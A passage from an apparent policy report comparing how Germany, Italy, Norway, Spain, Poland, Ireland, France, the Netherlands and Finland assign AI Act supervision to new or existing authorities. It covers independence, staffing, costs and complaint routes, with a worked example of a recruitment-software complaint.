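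The chamber also does not supervise the AI used by most German police officers, because they work for the Länder, whose own authorities supervise it. Article 74 applies to those authorities too, so each of the Länder has to solve the same problem of independence.

A rule on tax and customs looks more vulnerable. The Bundesnetzagentur needs the finance ministry's agreement before it can use its enforcement powers against a federal finance authority that it suspects of breaking the AI Act. If they cannot agree by a deadline the regulator sets, the case passes to the ministry. The government wanted to protect tax secrecy and the work of the tax authorities, but the ministry could end up judging its own administration, which is hard to reconcile with Article 70's impartiality requirement.

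The BfDI wanted closer cooperation between regulators and proposed that data protection authorities take part in complex cases and write binding guidelines for market surveillance authorities on data protection questions. The final law requires market surveillance authorities to involve data protection authorities where the latter's responsibilities are affected, but does not make the latter's guidelines binding. Data protection authorities also assess data protection in the Bundesnetzagentur's regulatory sandbox.

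### German staffing and first work

The government estimated that the Bundesnetzagentur would need 43 posts and about €13.5 million a year from 2026 to 2028. A later Deutscher Bundestag paper added two posts after the digital committee gave the regulator a register of high-risk systems in critical infrastructure. The bill also projected a need for 13 posts at the cybersecurity office and 4.6 at the BfDI. These figures are estimates of need and do not show how many people the authorities have hired.

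The estimates also weaken the case for choosing the Bundesnetzagentur because of its experience. According to the bill's notes, the coordination centre will need outside experts because internal staff often lack specialised knowledge of AI. The Bundesnetzagentur knows how to supervise products, including radio equipment, but it has to build AI expertise, just as a data protection authority would have to learn product regulation.

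The regulator's early work has been mostly advisory. When it received its powers in July, its AI Service Desk was already offering guidance to businesses and an online tool for estimating a system's risk level. The chamber's first annual report, due by 31 March 2027, should show whether supervision has begun.

### Italy: agencies close to the government

Italy's Law 132/2025, in force since October 2025, designates two government agencies. The national cybersecurity agency (ACN) is the market surveillance authority and single point of contact. The Agency for Digital Italy (AgID), which works on digital public services, is the notifying authority. The financial supervisors keep responsibility for AI in their sector. This gives technical supervision to an agency with technical staff and keeps certification separate from enforcement.

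The main criticism concerns independence. The prime minister appoints and can dismiss the head of ACN, and the prime minister or a delegated minister supervises AgID. In March 2024, while Italy was still preparing its law, the Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, told parliament and the government that his authority had the competence and independence the role required.

Article 70 does not clearly rule out the Italian model, because it leaves appointments and dismissals to member states. Article 74 is stricter for AI systems used in policing and justice, which suggests the EU's legislators deliberately left states more freedom elsewhere. An agency like ACN can therefore argue that it complies as long as ministers do not interfere in its cases.

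The critics' best answer is that a director who depends on the prime minister may hesitate to act against a ministry, even if nobody orders them not to. The risk is small when ACN investigates a private company's recruitment software and much greater when it investigates the government's own use of AI. Article 70 makes no exception for either case, and only the EU Court of Justice can settle how independent of the government an authority must be.

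The case for ACN is much weaker for police, migration and justice systems, because the prime minister can dismiss its head, which is hard to reconcile with the directive's protections. The Garante would be the obvious choice. Law 132/2025 leaves the Garante's existing powers intact but does not itself name it as a market surveillance authority under the AI Act.

### Norway: a telecoms regulator outside the EU

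Norway has also proposed its telecoms regulator, the Norwegian Communications Authority (Nkom). The draft AI law that the government published for consultation in June 2025 would make Nkom the coordinating market surveillance authority and contact point. Nkom already supervises radio equipment, so it has the kind of product experience that the German government valued in the Bundesnetzagentur.

Norway is outside the EU but takes part in its single market through the European Economic Area (EEA) Agreement, so Article 70 does not bind it in the way it binds Germany or Italy. An EU regulation becomes binding under the agreement only after the EEA Joint Committee adds it. The EU and the participating non-EU states make that decision by consensus. The decision can include adaptations to the regulation, and it may need approval from Norway's parliament before it takes effect.

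Even then, Norway has to make the regulation part of its national law, because international obligations do not automatically become domestic law there. Until both steps are complete, Nkom can prepare and advise but cannot enforce the AI Act. Norway was therefore not in breach when the EU's deadline passed. Once the Act binds Norway, the EFTA Surveillance Authority, rather than the Commission, will be responsible for acting against the country if it fails to comply.

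## Why have some states created a new agency or divided the work among many bodies?

Spain and Poland created new public bodies for AI instead of giving the lead to an existing regulator. Ireland, France, the Netherlands and Finland have left, or plan to leave, supervision with the authorities that already cover each sector. Most countries prefer to divide the work. Cabas Arráiz classes 67% of the 30 countries in his database as "federated" and 26.7% as centralised. Cullen International (2026), a research firm that surveyed 19 countries in April, found the same preference.

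These labels are rough. Cabas Arráiz counts the Netherlands as centralised, although the Dutch draft law names ten authorities. Poland's new body includes nominees from four existing regulators, and Ireland's divided system has a new central office.

### Spain: an agency older than the Act

The Spanish government created its supervisory agency, AESIA, by Royal Decree 729/2023, almost ten months before the EU adopted the AI Act. AESIA is an autonomous agency under the digital transformation ministry. It has its own statute, but it is closer to the government than a data protection authority would be.

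Spain's early start has had some results. In autumn 2025, the law firm DLA Piper compared seven countries and found that only Spain had a working regulatory sandbox, with legal guidance for twelve providers of high-risk systems. Companies were still waiting for AESIA's guidelines on the planned national law.

AESIA also shares the work with other bodies. The data protection authority deals with AI that processes biometric data, and the competition regulator and the Central Electoral Commission are due to support AESIA's supervision. DLA Piper counts 21 supporting authorities, but these may include many of Spain's 20 fundamental rights bodies under Article 77.

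Spain's government adopted a draft AI law in March 2025, and it was still a draft in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. AESIA needs the law mainly to impose fines. The AI Act sets maximum amounts but leaves the detailed rules on penalties to each state, and Spain's constitution requires administrative penalties to have a basis in an act of parliament. The government created AESIA by decree, but a decree presumably could not give it a full system of fines.

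The draft would also make the Directorate-General for Artificial Intelligence the notifying authority. The directorate belongs to the same ministry as AESIA, so one minister would be responsible for both certification and enforcement.

### Poland: a new commission with ministry staff

Poland's new authority is the Commission for the Development and Security of Artificial Intelligence, or KRiBSI. It is the market surveillance authority and single point of contact, while the digital minister is the notifying authority. The official journal's text of the law, Dziennik Ustaw's *Ustawa z dnia 3 lipca 2026 r. o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2026), gives KRiBSI seven voting members:

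- a chair, whom the lower house (the Sejm) appoints for five years with the Senate's consent
- two deputies, whom the chair appoints after an open competition
- four members nominated by the consumer and competition office, the financial supervisor, the broadcasting council and the telecoms regulator

The data protection authority has no seat, although the EDPB recommended giving it a leading role. The authority's president only names one of the five people who screen candidates for deputy.

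KRiBSI can inspect companies and public bodies, order corrections and impose the AI Act's fines. Companies can appeal against a fine to a specialised court in Warsaw. KRiBSI normally has to inspect remotely and give at least seven days' notice. It can visit the premises or skip the notice if it has good reason to suspect harm to life, health, safety or fundamental rights. The intelligence services are outside its remit, and the prime minister or a coordinating minister inspects their use of AI.

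A company can also pay 150 złoty (about €35) for a binding opinion on how the law applies to its case. KRiBSI has 30 days to answer, or 60 in complicated cases. If it misses the deadline, the law treats the company's own interpretation as KRiBSI's opinion. KRiBSI can correct a wrong opinion later, but the company must not be harmed for having followed it in the meantime. This is convenient for companies, but an overworked KRiBSI could be bound by interpretations it never examined.

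Two Polish foundations, Centrum Cyfrowe and Fundacja Instrat (2024), welcomed the plan for a separate commission because they thought it important for independent supervision. The law protects the chair, whom parliament can remove only on listed grounds such as a criminal conviction or long illness. But the digital ministry provides KRiBSI's office and staff, including its inspectors. This raises the same doubt about whether police and migration systems are supervised independently as the German chamber's use of the regulator's staff does.

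The technology industry chamber PIIT (2025) objected instead to a draft under which some members would come from other institutions and receive no separate pay. PIIT doubted that these members could act independently of their home institutions or would have time to keep up with the technology. The final law kept four unpaid members. KRiBSI needs five members present to vote, so the chair and deputies cannot decide anything without at least two of the four.

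### From the Sejm's vote to the first complaints

The Sejm passed the Polish bill on 11 June 2026. Two weeks later the Senate adopted 25 amendments (Senat, 2026). One gave the Senate a month to approve or reject the chair; if it did neither, the chair would be considered approved. The final act is dated 3 July. President Karol Nawrocki had signed it by 24 July, when Rzeczpospolita's *Skargi na AI i piaskownice dla firm* (2026) reported that KRiBSI could start work in November. The official journal published the act on 27 July. The rules on KRiBSI's organisation took effect two weeks later, but those on inspections and fines were delayed by three months.

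In Sieć Obywatelska Watchdog's *Apel o jawny wybór przewodniczącego KRiBSI* (2026), 22 civil society organisations asked parliament to publish the list of candidates for chair and hold a public hearing. The Senate held a hearing on 15 September with Pamela Krzypkowska, a former director of research and innovation at the digital ministry. Organisations asked her about the regulator's independence, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Pierwsze kontrole sztucznej inteligencji już w planie* (2026). She said the first inspections would cover systems that assess emotions at work and apps that digitally undress people in photographs.

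The Sejm appointed her three days later, subject to the Senate's consent, according to WirtualneMedia.pl's *Sejm powołał szefową Komisji Rozwoju i Bezpieczeństwa AI* (2026). By 30 September she was giving interviews as chair. The broadcasting council chose Marzena Paczuska as its member of the commission in October, according to WirtualneMedia.pl's *Była szefowa "Wiadomości" z KRRiT trafi do nowej państwowej komisji ds. AI* (2026). By early November the website of the new authority, KRiBSI, had announcements of its first meeting and the launch of online services, and a page for complaints.

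### Ireland: fifteen regulators and a new office

Ireland named 15 existing bodies as market surveillance authorities in Statutory Instrument 366 of 2025. The government chose this model to draw on their regulatory experience, according to the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *AI Office of Ireland established under the AI Regulation Bill 2026* (2026).

The central AI Office of Ireland is now an independent statutory body under the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026, which the president signed on 21 July. On 30 July the department announced the office's establishment and its first chief executive, Paul Byrne, and said it expected the office to be operational by 2 August. On 5 August, *AI Office of Ireland* (2026), on the website AI Ireland, also described the office as officially established.

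The office takes over from the enterprise minister as Ireland's single point of contact. It coordinates the other authorities, gives them access to technical experts and supports joint investigations. It must also promote AI innovation and adoption, which could conflict with supervision if the office gains enforcement powers of its own. The government intends to give it such powers by making it a market surveillance authority through a further statutory instrument, according to Matheson's *Irish Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 signed into law* (2026). The law firm also expected a second law in the autumn to take account of the Digital Omnibus on AI.

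The 2026 act creates an office and gives the market surveillance authorities powers to handle complaints and take enforcement measures, including compliance notices, prohibitions, seizures, fines and prosecution. Ireland had named its authorities in 2025 but did not give them this full set of national powers until the summer of 2026.

### France, the Netherlands and Finland

France wants its existing authorities to oversee AI. Under the plan DLA Piper describes, the data protection authority (CNIL) would enforce the ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the medicines agency would supervise AI in medical devices. The directorate for competition, consumer affairs and fraud control (DGCCRF) would coordinate the authorities and act as the single point of contact.

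The economy ministry's enterprise directorate, the DGE, supports the French strategy and has so far put educating companies ahead of punishing them. It has also published a useful diagram of which body supervises what, though companies that need it to find their regulator have some reason to prefer a single agency. The law behind the French plan was still a proposal in June 2026.

The Netherlands' draft, published in April 2026, names ten sectoral authorities, including the data protection authority (AP), the digital infrastructure inspectorate (RDI), the financial markets authority and the central bank. Each would be both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, whereas Italy separates these roles. The AP and the RDI would share the coordinating role, with the RDI as the single point of contact. The AP would get part of the leading role that the EDPB wanted for data protection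 authorities, but not the role of contact point.

In 2025, without waiting for a formal appointment, the AP consulted on the prohibited practices and published material on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions.

Since 1 January 2026, Finland has divided the work among existing market surveillance authorities under Law 1377/2025. These include the Energy Authority, the Medicines Agency and the transport and communications agency Traficom, which is the single point of contact. The four notifying authorities are Traficom, the Medicines Agency, the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment, and the Ministry of Social Affairs and Health.

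### One recruitment tool in six countries

Suppose that in all six countries a company sells software that scores recorded job interviews and ranks the applicants. The software uses another company's AI model, so national authorities, not the AI Office in Brussels, supervise it. A rejected applicant suspects that the software marked her down for her stammer.

Until the high-risk rules start to apply to recruitment software in December 2027, she needs a rule that is already in force. If the software judges her enthusiasm from her face or voice, for example, the ban on emotion recognition in the workplace may help her.

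| Country | Where her complaint would go | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | AESIA | Agency exists; national AI law still a draft in June 2026 |
| Poland | KRiBSI | Law in force; complaints page open |
| Ireland | The authority responsible for employment, presumably the Workplace Relations Commission | Authorities designated in 2025; enforcement law signed in July 2026 |
| France | Probably the CNIL | Proposal in June 2026 |
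| Netherlands | Probably the AP | Draft published in April 2026 |
| Finland | One of the existing authorities, with Traficom as contact point | Law in force |

Poland makes it clearest where to complain about recruitment software, because the same body supervises the software and takes the complaints. While the bill was in preparation, Poland's ombudsman, the Rzecznik Praw Obywatelskich (2025), argued that the right to complain requires a properly designed national procedure.

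A job applicant in France would probably go to the data protection authority, the CNIL, because the French plan makes it responsible for enforcing the workplace ban on emotion recognition. In the Netherlands, the applicant would probably go to the AP, the Dutch data protection authority, which already works on automated decisions about people. In Finland, the authorities for energy, transport and medicines have no obvious connection with hiring, so the applicant would do best to ask Traficom where to go.

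### Expertise and visibility

The case for sector regulators is strong for surgical robots, because the medicines agency already understands the devices. Recruitment software has no equivalent regulator. Labour inspectors, equality bodies and data protection authorities each understand part of the problem, but few of them are likely to know how to test a model that ranks job applicants.

A specialised AI authority can lack expertise in some of the fields where AI is used. The four regulators that nominate members of Poland's KRiBSI cover consumer protection, finance, broadcasting and telecoms, and none specialises in employment. The chief labour inspector may only propose candidates for KRiBSI's advisory council. KRiBSI can invite outside experts to its meetings, but they have no vote.

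Ireland's arrangement suits this case better, at least in principle. An employment authority can investigate the complaint and ask the AI Office for technical help. France plans a similar arrangement, in which a government centre for digital expertise and the national cybersecurity agency would support the regulators. A country can therefore concentrate technical expertise without concentrating legal powers. The arrangement depends on the central experts having enough time to handle requests from many authorities.

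A single agency is easier for people with complaints to find. The headline of Rzeczpospolita's interview with Krzypkowska, *Szefowa Komisji ds. AI* (2026), reported that the first complaints were already arriving at the end of September, before the law's chapters on inspections and fines had taken effect. She said in the interview that she wanted to concentrate on present-day risks, including AI that decides who gets a job. A divided system can be almost as easy to use if its contact point forwards complaints to the right authority, as German law requires the Bundesnetzagentur to do. Otherwise, a job applicant with a complaint has to work out which authority is responsible.

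### Speed and cost

Critics of new agencies object to how long they take to set up. In Poland, KRiBSI first met little more than three months after the law was published, but the legislation itself took much longer. The digital ministry was already holding its second consultation on the bill in October 2024.

France and the Netherlands have the same problem even though they are using existing authorities, because they also need a law to extend those authorities' powers. Ireland's statutory instrument was quicker, but the country still needed an act of parliament for enforcement. Spain has had an agency since 2023 but was still waiting for its law in June 2026. Speed therefore seems to have depended more on how quickly each country could legislate than on whether it chose a new agency or existing authorities.

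There is less evidence on cost. Poland's law caps public spending on its implementation at 23.74 million złoty (roughly €5.5 million) in 2027, rising to 29.68 million złoty in 2035. The 2027 cap is less than half the annual amount the German government expected the Bundesnetzagentur, an existing regulator, to need. A new agency is therefore not necessarily more expensive than using an existing regulator, although Polish salaries are lower and the two figures cover different tasks.

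The Polish cap may also be too low. If spending is likely to exceed it, KRiBSI's chair must cut costs, even though Article 70 requires adequate resources regardless of the national budget. The cost of a divided system is harder to measure because it is spread across the budgets of ten or fifteen authorities, which all need some staff who understand AI.

### Gaps and inconsistent decisions

When the work is divided, every regulator may think a case is another's responsibility. Recruitment software is a likely example because it is not a traditional regulated product and raises questions of employment, discrimination and data protection. A law can prevent this by naming a default authority, as Germany's does.

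A new agency reduces that risk but does not remove overlap between authorities. If the interview software processes the Polish applicant's personal data unlawfully, the data protection authority can act under data protection law while KRiBSI examines the same software under the AI Act. The Polish law requires the two authorities to cooperate, but they could still disagree about what the company should change.

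Neither model prevents authorities in different countries from reaching different conclusions about the same software. Articles 79 and 81 of the AI Act set out a procedure for handling such differences. An authority that restricts a system on its own market must inform the Commission and the other states. If another state's authority or the Commission objects in time, the Commission decides whether the restriction is justified. If nobody objects, the other states must also take appropriate measures. A state that has not yet designated a market surveillance authority cannot easily take those measures, so the software could remain on sale there after Poland had banned it.
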